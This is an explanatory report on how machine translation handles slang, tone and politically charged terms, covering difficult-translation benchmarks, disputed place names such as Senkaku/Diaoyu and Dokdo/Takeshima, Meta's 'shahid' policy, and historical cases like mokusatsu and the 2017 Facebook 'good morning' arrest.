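The evaluators in that study had degrees in translation, and they too found the work difficult. Their scores for 22% of the source texts differed so much that the researchers sent the translations back for another round. An error rate for slang or poetry therefore depends partly on who judges the translations.

### Tests made of failures

The leading systems now do so well on standard tests that researchers have trouble telling them apart. The report on the 2025 contest, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For 2026, the organisers considered adding tests of formal and informal voice, and of how well systems reproduce slang and emotional spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu".

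*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 3,456 deliberately difficult examples in 109 languages. From May to September 2026, more than 300 contributors submitted texts that they expected software to mistranslate. For each text, they had to supply a correct translation and rules for what any translation must get right. A text was accepted only if at most two of about ten systems passed.

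The researchers then tested 29 models on 911 of the hardest examples, using a language model to check the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 37% and 44% of them, depending on which model did the checking, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed between 28% and 36%. Google Translate passed fewer than 4%.

Zouhar and colleagues selected the texts because systems failed on them, and they warn that the results do not estimate typical quality. The results therefore do not show that Gemini gets more than half of all translations wrong. Contributors who were trying to make the systems fail made about ten attempts for every example they submitted. This suggests that current models handle most difficult sentences, including many that a bilingual person expects them to get wrong.

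The benchmark is more useful for finding out why models fail. The models in this experiment passed 7% of the examples on average, 13% when they had to write their own rules first, and 90% when the prompt included the contributor's rules. They could usually produce a good translation once somebody had pointed out the difficulty, but they rarely identified it themselves. Part of the improvement from the contributor's rules is trivial, because some of them practically contain the answer.

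Some articles on AI translation quote much higher error rates for apparently ordinary use. Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, reports that in 2025 Alibaba researchers found "hallucination" rates between 33% and nearly 60% across 17 models and 11 language pairs. Voss does not explain how the researchers chose their texts. If they chose texts on which systems had already failed, the rates would be no better a guide to ordinary translation than Gemini's result on Zouhar's benchmark.

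Hallucination rates also depend on how the term is defined. In the translation literature, a hallucination is traditionally output that is unfaithful to the source, such as invented content. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) also counts refusals and answers in the wrong language, neither of which involves misunderstanding an idiom. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found rates well above 10% for some translation directions and linked hallucinations mainly to low-resource languages and to translation out of English.

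Voss also cites a 2026 report by the translation technology company Intento, in which language models had a median of 31 errors per 1,000 words, weighted by severity, and dedicated translation engines had 58. This is a different measure from the earlier ones. None of these numbers is an estimate of how often software mistranslates an idiom, and the range of 33% to 60% should not be used as one.

### Measuring tone

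An evaluator can check the translation of an idiom against the idiom's dictionary meaning. For tone, researchers often measure how much it shifts in translation. A program scores the source text and the translation for sentiment, perhaps from −1 for hostile to +1 for favourable, and the researchers subtract one score from the other. They can measure formality the same way. In French or German, they can also count the formal and familiar words for "you".

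Researchers have long compiled lists of positive and negative words. In 2016, Hannah Rashkin, Sameer Singh and Yejin Choi proposed "connotation frames", which record in more detail what an English verb implies about the people and things in a sentence. For "the army seized the town", the frame would record whether the writer seems to approve of the army or sympathise with the town, and whether the event harmed either of them. A researcher could compare the frames for "seized" and "took" to see which judgements a translation had lost, but would need frames for both languages to compare a Russian text with an English one.

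Average shifts can hide the flattening that matters for political texts. In an invented example, one sentence has troops "liberating" a town and scores +0.6, while another has them "seizing" it and scores −0.6. The software translates both verbs as "took", which scores 0. The shifts are −0.6 and +0.6, so they average zero, although both sentences have lost their point of view. Researchers can catch this by averaging the size of the shifts regardless of direction, which gives 0.6.

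The scoring program may also score two languages differently. If it rates neutral Russian as slightly more hostile than neutral English, it will report a shift in tone even in a perfect translation. Researchers can estimate this effect by scoring careful human translations of the same texts.

Mistranslated slang is easier to count. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) introduces a "Slang Success Rate", which checks a system's output against a list of acceptable translations. GPT-5 makes the list by finding the slang in each Chinese post and its counterpart in a reference translation, then adding other acceptable wordings. The method depends on GPT-5 recognising the slang, which translation systems can also fail to do.

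The benchmark by Zouhar and colleagues has some of the clearest recent examples of lost tone, though it can't show how common such errors are. A language model labelled 453 of the difficulties as slang, 269 as preserving style and 138 as intensity. In one example, a German speaker sarcastically tells somebody that they have done a great job. Two of the three systems shown turned this into sincere praise, despite instructions to make the tone clear. Another example, a Greek text about a power cut and a missed deadline, uses an idiom that means everything has gone wrong. The model Gemma 4 translated it as "Cry me a river", which mocks the people complaining.

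A mistranslation can change intensity as well as facts. GPT-5.4 Mini translated a Hausa sentence about a rainy season with torrential rain to say that the rain "falls in patches". A reader of the translation would have no reason to suspect that the original described a downpour.

The collection also contains a test of deliberate ambiguity. A famous Latin prophecy to a soldier reads, without punctuation, "you will go you will return never in war you will perish". The soldier survives if "never" applies to "you will perish", but not if it applies to "you will return". Most models added commas in their German translations that made the prophecy say he would survive. A human translator kept both readings open by leaving the punctuation out. One old riddle is weak evidence of how models would treat a communiqué, but translators face the same kind of choice when diplomats leave a sentence ambiguous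 on purpose.

### From error rates to harm

The severity ratings in the Chinese study measure how much an error hurts a reader's understanding of a text, but not what the reader does next. A system that mistranslates 1% of a million posts about football makes 10,000 errors, and probably nobody suffers, but a single error in an ultimatum could matter more than all of them. To estimate harm, a researcher would also need to know who reads the translation, what they decide based on it, and whether somebody checks it first.

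Some errors are also harder to notice than others. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 to 100 with the source text in view. At first, the human translations averaged 81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 77. After the raters saw rules describing each difficulty, the averages changed to 91 and 68. So even bilingual readers missed or forgave many of Gemini's errors until they were told what to look for. The raters may also have taken some of the rules more seriously than they would have on their own.

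Someone who reads only the translation will notice few errors except obvious nonsense, such as a man with dough in his belly. A newer system that makes fewer errors could therefore mislead readers more often if it replaces the nonsense with plausible mistakes.

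## What happens to politically charged words and disputed names?

Two bilingual judges can usually agree on what an idiom means. They may also agree on what some political words mean but still disagree about how to translate them, because every available wording is associated with one side of a dispute.

Russian and Ukrainian state media, for example, differ in how they describe Crimea, which Russia took from Ukraine in 2014. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, includes coverage from both. Russian outlets report that 96.77% of voters in the 2014 referendum backed joining Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write of an "illegitimate annexation". Russian outlets describe the dimensions and construction milestones of the bridge Russia built to the peninsula, while Ukrainian outlets describe it as a link to illegally annexed land.

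Suppose a Russian official speaks of Crimea's воссоединение, or "reunification". A translator who writes "reunification" passes on the official's claim that Crimea was Russian all along. "Annexation" replaces the claim with an accusation, and "change of status" hides that the official made a claim. For a speech, "reunification" is clearly best, since readers want to know what the official said. The choice is harder when the ordinary word in the target language is the term the other side prefers. Software that simply writes normal, fluent text will then use that word and change the speaker's position.

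### The NHK subtitles

This happened to NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, with a group of uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. China claims the islands and calls them Diaoyu.

NHK streams an English television channel online, and in April 2020 it began offering the stream with machine-translated subtitles. In March 2022 it added Ukrainian to the existing languages, which were Chinese in both scripts, French, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese, according to ABU's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022). According to a Jiji Press report, *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), Google's translation software converted English subtitles, made from the programme's audio, into the other languages in real time. Viewers saw a notice that the translation was automatic and might be imperfect.

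On 10 February 2025, an NHK employee noticed the phrases "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Diaoyu Islands under Japanese control" in the Chinese subtitles of a four o'clock news report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. NHK shut down its multilingual subtitle service that day, in all nine languages, and announced the decision two days later. By then, staff checking the previous week's broadcasts had found similar subtitles from the past four days, according to *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a news report in the AI Incident Database. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, told reporters that the translations were too unstable for NHK and that it urgently needed its own translation system, according to the Yomiuri newspaper's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

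NHK had already been in trouble over the same islands six months before it closed a service in nine languages over one name in one of them. In August 2024 a Chinese newscaster on its Chinese-language news said on air that the islands were Chinese territory. Inaba apologised at a meeting of the governing party, and NHK ended the newscaster's contract, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The senior director for international services later resigned, and Inaba and three other executives gave up half their pay for a month, according to *NHK Director Resigns over Chinese Staff Member's Controversial Comments*. The earlier incident probably explains much of NHK's speed in February, although Inaba did not give it as a reason.

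### Was "Diaoyu" a mistake?

Some errors about names are beyond dispute. The Straits Times' *Lost in translation?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Japanese trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, complained that X's translation of a post about meeting the prime minister of Bangladesh named an ousted predecessor instead.

The NHK subtitles identified the right islands, since "Diaoyu" is what Chinese speakers ordinarily call them. English speakers likewise say "Florence" for the city Italians call Firenze, but that difference would not lead an Italian broadcaster to cancel a service. A Chinese viewer would have understood the subtitled sentence at once, but would also have found it odd. It used China's name for the islands while following Japan's position that they are in Okinawa Prefecture, where no Chinese official would place them.

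A Chinese translation can keep the Japanese name "Senkaku Islands" by carrying its characters over as 尖阁诸岛 (*Jiange Zhudao*), as Japan's foreign ministry does in its own Chinese texts. Many Chinese readers would take that as a political statement, but NHK wanted to make that statement. The software used the usual Chinese name instead, which was wrong for this client.

Translators often have to choose between the speaker's wording and the wording readers are used to, and the right choice depends on what the translation is for. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of national bias in language models, told its translators to use פרלמנט for "parliament" in Hebrew, even though "Knesset" may sound more natural. "Knesset" means the Israeli parliament, and the researchers needed questions that did not point to any one country. A news agency writing for Israelis might well prefer "Knesset".

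Software can follow an instruction of this kind. *ATD-Trans* (2026), a collection of Japanese travel writing with English translations, includes a passage about a shrine at Ise. One model translated the shrine's name as "Outer Shrine", but used "Ise-Jingu Geku" when the researchers supplied that term in the prompt. NHK could have specified *Jiange* in the same way.

A fixed rule to write *Jiange* would have created another problem. The programme was about China's reaction, so it may have quoted Chinese officials. If an official in Beijing said "Diaoyu", NHK's English version would have changed it to "Senkaku". Translating that back as "Diaoyu" would restore what the official said, while *Jiange* would misquote the official in their own language. A careful human translator would use "Diaoyu" in the quotations and *Jiange* in NHK's narration. Subtitling software that receives one line of English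 at a time often can't tell quotation from narration.

### Dokdo, Takeshima and the Liancourt Rocks

South Koreans have made the same complaint as NHK, this time in a dispute with Japan. South Korea controls a pair of islets that it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. In April 2026 Seo Kyungduk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University who campaigns on such matters, protested that Google Translate turns "Dokdo" into 竹島 ("Takeshima") when translating into Japanese. Asia Economy's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?* reports that Seo called this "clearly a mistake" and pointed to a Netflix show whose Japanese subtitles spelled the Korean name phonetically, as ドクト.

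Seo also objected that Google translates "kimchi" into Chinese as *paocai*, a word for Chinese pickled vegetables. South Korea's official guidelines have called for *xinqi* instead since 2021, though that word helps only readers who have learned what it means. Seo has a better case on accuracy here than with Dokdo and Takeshima, which are names for the same rocks, because kimchi and *paocai* are different foods.

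Keeping whichever name the speaker used would satisfy both NHK and Seo, but South Korean officials do not follow this rule when the name is Japanese. Each February, Japan's Shimane Prefecture holds an event that it calls "Takeshima Day" (Kim, *Yahoo Japan Weather App Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory*). *Statement by Spokesperson of Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Republic of Korea* (2026), the South Korean foreign ministry's protest in English, refers to the "so-called 'Dokdo Day'". The ministry replaced the name in the event's title. Seo criticises Google for the same substitution, although the ministry's was deliberate.

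A third name doesn't settle the matter either. English speakers often call the islets the Liancourt Rocks, after a French whaling ship, and neither government uses that name to press its claim. Seo asked followers abroad to check Google Maps, and they found "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 countries, according to Asia Economy's *Google Labels Dokdo as "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 Countries*. Seo counts all 42 as errors. If the islets are simply Korean, as Seo holds, avoiding the Korean name is a concession to Japan.

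Companies often avoid such arguments by showing each country its own version. Google Maps displays "Dokdo" in South Korea and "Takeshima" in Japan, and Asia Economy reports the same of Instagram and the flight-tracking app Flightradar24. A mapmaker did something similar in September 2026, when Japan objected to a world map that coloured four disputed islands as Russian. The mapmaker agreed to revise the Japanese-language version and leave the English one unchanged, according to News On Japan's *Japan Challenges World Map Showing Disputed Islands in Russia's Color*. Google Translate's "Takeshima" has the same effect, intended or not, because Japanese readers see the Japanese name even when a Korean wrote the sentence.

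A newspaper can also print both names. In *Japan's broadcaster NHK slammed*, Ryall's report on the 2024 broadcast for a Hong Kong paper, a caption gives the islands' Chinese name, Diaoyu, before their Japanese name, Senkaku. Using both names shows readers that a dispute exists, which a single name can't do. But it takes up room that a live subtitle doesn't have, and somebody still has to decide which name goes first.

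### "Shahid" and "martyr"

The Arabic word *shahid* (شهيد, also spelled "shaheed") has a range of meanings that no English word matches, whereas disputed place names at least refer to the same place. Dictionaries usually translate *shahid* as "martyr". Arabic speakers use it to honour people who died carrying out attacks, but also for soldiers, civilians killed in political violence and people who died in a natural disaster. It is also a first name and a surname.

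Suppose that a hospital announces three *shuhada*, the plural of *shahid*, after an air strike. The choices in English all change something:

| English wording | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|
| three martyrs | suggests that they died for a cause, and that the hospital approves of it |
| three dead | loses the respect that the Arabic word expresses |
| three victims | keeps some sympathy but loses the honour, and stresses that somebody wronged them |
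| three *shahids* | keeps the word, but leaves readers to guess which meaning applies |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, based a rule on the first of these translations. It keeps a list of "dangerous" organisations and people, including terrorist groups, and it removed every post that called a listed person a *shahid* because it counted this as praise. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms.

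Meta asked for advice in February 2023 from its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions. Its explanation to the Board shows that it had, in effect, judged the Arabic word *shahid* by the connotation of its English translation. Meta acknowledged that *shahid* has several meanings and no direct English equivalent, but said it had classed the word as praise because a "martyr" in English is somebody who suffered or died for a justified cause.

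In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban, which it said ignored the word's complexity and affected Arabic speakers most. The Board had almost finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, so it waited to see how people used the word during the war, then kept its recommendations. Under these, Meta would remove a post calling a listed person *shahid* only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack. The exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would apply again.

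Meta had proposed six such signals, including military language, and did not immediately accept the Board's shorter list. In May 2024 it promised to test that list on real posts. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), the company committed to the change in full on 2 July because the first results suggested that the three signals caught the most harmful posts. Critics disagreed about whether Meta had gone too far or not far enough. CyberWell, a group that tracks antisemitism online, warned in *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* that prohibited content would stay up. The digital-rights group SMEX found Meta's response to the Board vague and short on concrete steps.

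The Board's approach of looking at the rest of the post would also help a translator. "Martyr" is more likely to be the right translation if the post includes a picture of a rifle than if it lists earthquake casualties, but software that receives only the text can't take the picture into account.

### Slogans

People who share a language sometimes disagree about what a slogan means. "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel. Some people who chant it are demanding equal rights for everyone who lives there. Others want Israel to disappear, and many Jews hear a call to drive them out or kill them. In September 2024, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that three posts containing the phrase could stay up because the words alone did not establish which meaning a speaker intended.

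A translator should therefore keep the slogan as ambiguous as the original, but Arabic makes this difficult. "Free" can be translated as *hurra*, an adjective that describes a free country, or as a verb meaning "will be liberated", which suggests a struggle against somebody. Arabic also has an established slogan that begins with the same words and ends "Palestine is Arab". A good translator renders an idiom with the set phrase that speakers of the target language already use, but doing so here would turn a vague demand into a much more specific one.

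Leaving a word untranslated can change its meaning too. *Intifada* is an ordinary Arabic word for an uprising, and Iraqis use it for their 1991 revolt against Saddam Hussein. In English it almost always refers to two Palestinian uprisings, the second of which many people associate with suicide bombings. The slogan "globalise the intifada" can therefore sound more violent in English than in Arabic. Nobody seems to have measured how translation software handles slogans like this.

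### Models from different countries

If charged words force a choice, models built in different countries might choose differently, but there is little direct evidence from translation. In the most relevant experiment, *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) asked eight American, Chinese and French models to translate recipes into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. A model asked in Ukrainian to translate a borscht recipe into the aggressor's language had to decide who the aggressor was, or ask.

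Across 15,680 responses, the eight models mostly chose an output language without asking for clarification. All eight tended towards Russian when prompted in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and towards Arabic when prompted in Hebrew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often. Claude's responses covered only 11 pairs of prompt and output language, compared with 35 to 42 for the four Chinese models.

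But the results don't divide neatly by country. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite linked 39 pairs, about as many as the Chinese models, and when GPT-5 chose a language, its choices resembled theirs. No model defaulted to its developer's language. Russian was the most common choice other than English for almost every combination of model and charged word, so a model may have picked it for reasons largely unrelated to who is whose enemy. The experiment also tested how models interpret an instruction, and a model that guesses who the "aggressor" is might still translate the word faithfully in a speech.

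Gorovaia and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Levit and colleagues looked at translated texts. The study found a leftward slant in translations from Hebrew into English and a rightward one from English into Hebrew, but not consistently across models.

Researchers have tested how models answer questions much more than how they translate. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked models in the claimants' languages who owns 251 disputed territories, and the answers changed with the language. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) included the Dokdo and Senkaku disputes. Its models adapted to the language of the question on plain facts, but their answers on disputed matters showed the influence of the culture where they were trained.

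*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English, and 15 took inconsistent positions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages on the benchmark's own standard, while GPT-5.2 had perfect scores. Ten prompts are too few to rank models, and none of these tests shows that a model would alter the wording of a text it was asked to translate, since the text already supplies a position and the model doesn't have to take one.

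### Learned, imposed or inserted

A slanted translation can come from the text a model learned from, from its provider's decisions or from users who tamper with it. The training text is enough to explain the NHK subtitles, since most Chinese writing says "Diaoyu" and a system that has learned from it will too. A system can also repeat a territorial claim that its provider's own country rejects. In October 2025, when users searched for "Japanese territory", the AI search of Naver, a South Korean company, included Dokdo and cited Japan's foreign ministry, according to Financial News' *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (2025).

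Developers also influence a chat model during post-training, the later stage that teaches it to answer questions well and behave as the company wants. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after this stage. They described incidents such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, swapped the countries' names, and had each model choose which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 preferred China at odds of about 18 to 1.

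After post-training, the three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as this six to one would occur one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also concede that the earlier versions may have had preferences the test could not detect. Their result still makes it hard to attribute Qwen's slant to Chinese training text alone.

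Providers can also impose rules on the finished service. *Relative Bias* (2025) tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with 100 questions on topics sensitive for China. Its answers on DeepSeek's own website stood out from those of other models, but the copy hosted by Amazon answered much as the others did, which suggests that the difference came from the website. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites other research that located censorship in the model itself, as well as work linking refusals and inaccuracies in Chinese models to China's 2023 rules for AI services. The findings about where the censorship occurs can both hold if DeepSeek trained the model to avoid some topics and filtered more of them on its site.

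User influence is the hardest kind to prove. Google Maps accepts suggested edits, and when it labelled a different Korean island "Dokdo", a Japanese newspaper guessed that a confused Korean user was responsible, according to Asia Economy's *Only Focused on Dokdo*. A larger accusation comes from People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Its article *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* (2026) alleges that Japanese right-wing groups are feeding slanted history into training data, so that models answering in Japanese call the Nanjing Massacre the "fall of Nanjing". China is a party to this dispute, and a model could also pick up the milder phrase from ordinary Japanese books.

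Two episodes with Google Translate show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. In 2021 it reportedly turned "China breaks promise" into "China keeps promise" but translated the same sentence correctly for other countries, according to OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Politically Sensitive Phrases, Causing Misinformation Outrage*. In spring 2025, Taiwanese media reported that harmless phrases such as "do you need help" produced warnings that Chinese people were in danger of being killed, and one outlet asked in a headline whether a Chinese engineer was calling for rescue. The fault was reportedly fixed, according to OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations*. Both OECD entries rest on AI-written summaries of news coverage, and neither establishes a cause.

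The 2021 error could have come from the training data, because official Chinese text often praises China for keeping its promises. It could equally have come from users, whom Google invited for years to suggest better translations. Testers could have distinguished these explanations by rewording the sentence. If "China violated its pledge" had also come out as praise, the training data would be the more likely cause, while an error limited to one exact phrase would suggest tampering. The 2025 output fits neither explanation well. It was unrelated to the phrases people typed in, which is typical of a system inventing text, and it was not flattering to Beijing.

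## Which translation errors have had political consequences?

Nobody has shown that either of those Google Translate errors changed a decision by a government, a court or a police force. To show that a mistranslation had consequences, a historian needs the original words, the translation people read, someone who acted on it, and a reason to think that person would have acted differently with a better translation. Accounts of famous mistranslations often include the first two but give no evidence for the others.

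The best-known cases are older than the software and involve human translators. The most famous of them is probably not a mistranslation at all.

### *Mokusatsu* and Hiroshima

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if it refused. Two days later Prime Minister Kantarō Suzuki told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word combines the characters for "silence" and "kill". American monitors translated it as "ignore it entirely", and nine days after the press conference the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

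The claim that a mistranslation led to the bomb dates from 1950, when Kazuo Kawai, who taught Far Eastern history at Stanford University, argued that Suzuki had meant only to withhold comment. Kawai relied on notes and diaries about discussions in Japan's Foreign Office. The foreign minister, Shigenori Tōgō, was hoping that the Soviet Union would mediate, so the government had a reason to say nothing while it waited to hear from Moscow. *Harper's* magazine ran a version of the story in 1953. The US Department of Defense's *Mokusatsu*, a 1968 essay from a National Security Agency journal, retells it as a warning to linguists and blames the translator for not adding a note that the word could mean something milder.

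Saiji Hasegawa's account also supports Kawai's side. Hasegawa attended the press conference and translated the statement into English for Domei, Japan's semi-official news agency. He remembered Suzuki answering "no comment", and later said that he should have used that phrase, but that nobody in Japan knew it at the time.

The opposing case relies mainly on the rest of Suzuki's answer, which the US State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki* reproduces in the monitors' translation. Suzuki called the declaration "nothing but a rehash of the Cairo Declaration", an Allied statement of 1943, and found no important value in it. He said Japan could only "ignore it entirely and resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war". Naimushin (2021) points out in *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* that the milder translation makes little difference.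 Even if Suzuki meant only to withhold comment on the declaration, he was still refusing to surrender by saying Japan would fight on.

The dictionaries also support Naimushin. The 1918 and 1931 editions of a standard Japanese-English dictionary gave "ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". A softer sense, "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", appeared in the 1954 edition, four years after Kawai's article, and was gone by 1974. The National Security Agency essay opens with the 1954 definition, and so judges a wartime translator by an edition published after the war.

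Naimushin is less convincing when he takes Hasegawa's remark that nobody knew "the expression" to mean that *mokusatsu* was unfamiliar in Japan. The word had been in dictionaries since at least 1918, and Hasegawa more likely meant the English phrase "no comment". His memory therefore still supports Kawai, but only weakly, because Domei had already announced the day before the press conference that the government would ignore the declaration and fight to the bitter end.

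American leaders also had better evidence of Japan's position than one word. They were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, including one of 12 July in which Tōgō told the ambassador in Moscow that Japan would fight on as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. The order to use the bomb is dated 25 July, a day before the declaration. President Truman could have cancelled it if Japan had accepted the terms, but a reply of "no comment" would not have counted as acceptance.

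Most historians, including Chalmers Johnson and Herbert Bix, conclude that the Allies understood Suzuki correctly. His answer mattered, since Truman apparently referred to it on 6 August as Japan's rejection of the ultimatum, but the choice between translating it as "ignore" or "withhold comment" probably made no difference. Kawai may still have been right about what the Foreign Office wanted. The army was pressing Suzuki to reject the terms outright, and he may have made a cautious policy sound defiant before anyone translated his words.

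### Two literal translations of Khrushchev

On 18 November 1956, two weeks after Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev addressed Western ambassadors at a reception in Moscow. He told them that history was on the Soviet side and added, "Мы вас похороним". His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated this as "We will bury you". Envoys from twelve NATO countries and Israel left the room, and many Americans took the sentence as a nuclear threat.

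Sukhodrev translated Khrushchev's words accurately as "We will bury you". Those who think he misled his listeners argue Khrushchev meant that communism would outlive capitalism. Marx and Engels had written that the bourgeoisie produces its own grave-diggers, and Khrushchev explained himself along those lines in 1963 when he said, "Your own working class will bury you." People often suggest "We shall be present at your funeral" as a better translation.

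But English speakers also use "bury" to mean "outlive", as in "she buried three husbands", so the English sentence allowed both readings, as the Russian one did. An interpreter who chose the funeral version would have decided on the spot that the leader of a nuclear power, known for strong language, had intended no threat. The ambassadors might reasonably have preferred to make that judgment themselves.

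The effect of this sentence is hard to separate from that of the rest of the speech. The envoys walked out on a whole tirade, and American headlines the next day described them as angry "again". But people remembered the phrase longer than the rest. When Khrushchev visited the United States in 1959, the mayor of Los Angeles was still responding to it: "You shall not bury us and we shall not bury you." So the phrase probably hardened American opinion, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision about weapons or negotiations, or that the funeral version would have been received much better that month.

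Khrushchev's other famous phrase was a threat that was lost in translation. To show somebody "Kuzma's mother" (кузькина мать) is a Russian idiom for punishing them in an unspecified way, roughly "to teach them a lesson". Khrushchev reportedly boasted that the Soviet Union would overtake America, then promised to show the Americans Kuzma's mother, and the startled interpreter produced an awkward sentence about the mother of a man called Kuzma.

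This literal translation made a threat sound like nonsense, and the only known result was confusion. The one at the Moscow reception may have made a boast sound like a threat. Soviet engineers later nicknamed the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb ever tested, "Kuzma's mother".

### An arrest over a morning greeting

The strongest case against translation software is that of a Palestinian construction worker who was held in custody for a few hours after Facebook mistranslated his post. On 15 October 2017 he posted a photograph of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette, at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He added a morning greeting in Arabic, which Facebook translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

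Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement over a Facebook post that said "good morning". *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that officers read the translation together with the post's photograph of a bulldozer, a vehicle attackers had used before. Euronews (2017) reported that police discovered the translation error while questioning him and released him after a few hours.

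The greeting was harder to translate than "good morning" suggests. Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, identified it as the single word يصبحهم, literally "may He make them spend the morning". It appears to be short for a colloquial blessing that asks God to give people a good morning. The software therefore had to translate a shortened idiom in a dialect that was probably rare in its training data.

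The same readers made several informed guesses about what caused the error. Changing one letter gives يذبحهم, "he slaughters them", and dropping one gives a verb that can mean "hurt". The original verb also has a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning", which one Arabic speaker had never come across in use. Another reader suspected that the software had translated from Arabic into Hebrew through English.

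Facebook had announced a switch to neural translation two months before the arrest. Necip Fazil Ayan, its engineering manager for language technologies, said at the time that people use a lot of informal language on the site, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. After the arrest, Ayan admitted the error and apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo.

The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that police confirmed they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement, but would neither confirm nor deny *Haaretz*'s fuller account.

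With a correct translation, the police would have had only a picture of a man drinking coffee at work. The translation error was necessary for the arrest but not sufficient, because somebody also had to decide that a machine translation was enough to justify an arrest.

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, describes two cases in which American judges threw out evidence after police relied on Google Translate. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper asked a driver for permission to search his car. The software used *buscar*, which means to look for something, and the driver agreed. The trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs, but a federal court ruled that the driver had not clearly consented to a search. In Pennsylvania in 2018, the software turned one of a driver's answers into a jumble involving a bear, a girl and a suitcase,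 and the trooper searched the car anyway. He had professionally translated consent forms with him but did not use them.

These rulings had legal rather than political consequences, but they show what good evidence looks like. The judges could compare the question with its translation, and they based their decision on whether the other person had understood it.

### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook's Burmese translations made the opposite error, making something dangerous look harmless. In August 2018 Reuters published an investigation into hatred on Facebook of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Its reporters had found a year-old post in Burmese that urged people to kill every Rohingya they saw and leave none alive. Facebook translated it into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", according to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya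 posts*. Facebook switched off Burmese translation on 28 August.

By then, about 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country within a year. UN investigators had called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", according to The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018). The mistranslation can't have incited anyone who read the post in Burmese, but it could have hidden the incitement from outsiders who relied on the English, such as a foreign journalist or a human rights worker. There is no record of a particular person being misled by the rainbow translation.

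The feature was back by January 2020, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar. The country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, posted about the visit in Burmese on her official page, and Facebook's English translation gave his name as "Mr Shithole". According to Arab News' *Facebook* (2020), the company said its system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese data and had produced a guess. The company tested similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" and got the same result.

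Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the name, apologised, and switched off Burmese translation again, according to Global Voices (2020). Google Translate had translated the name correctly. The two leaders still signed dozens of agreements on the Saturday that journalists were posting screenshots of the insult, so China evidently did not hold Myanmar responsible for an American company's mistake.

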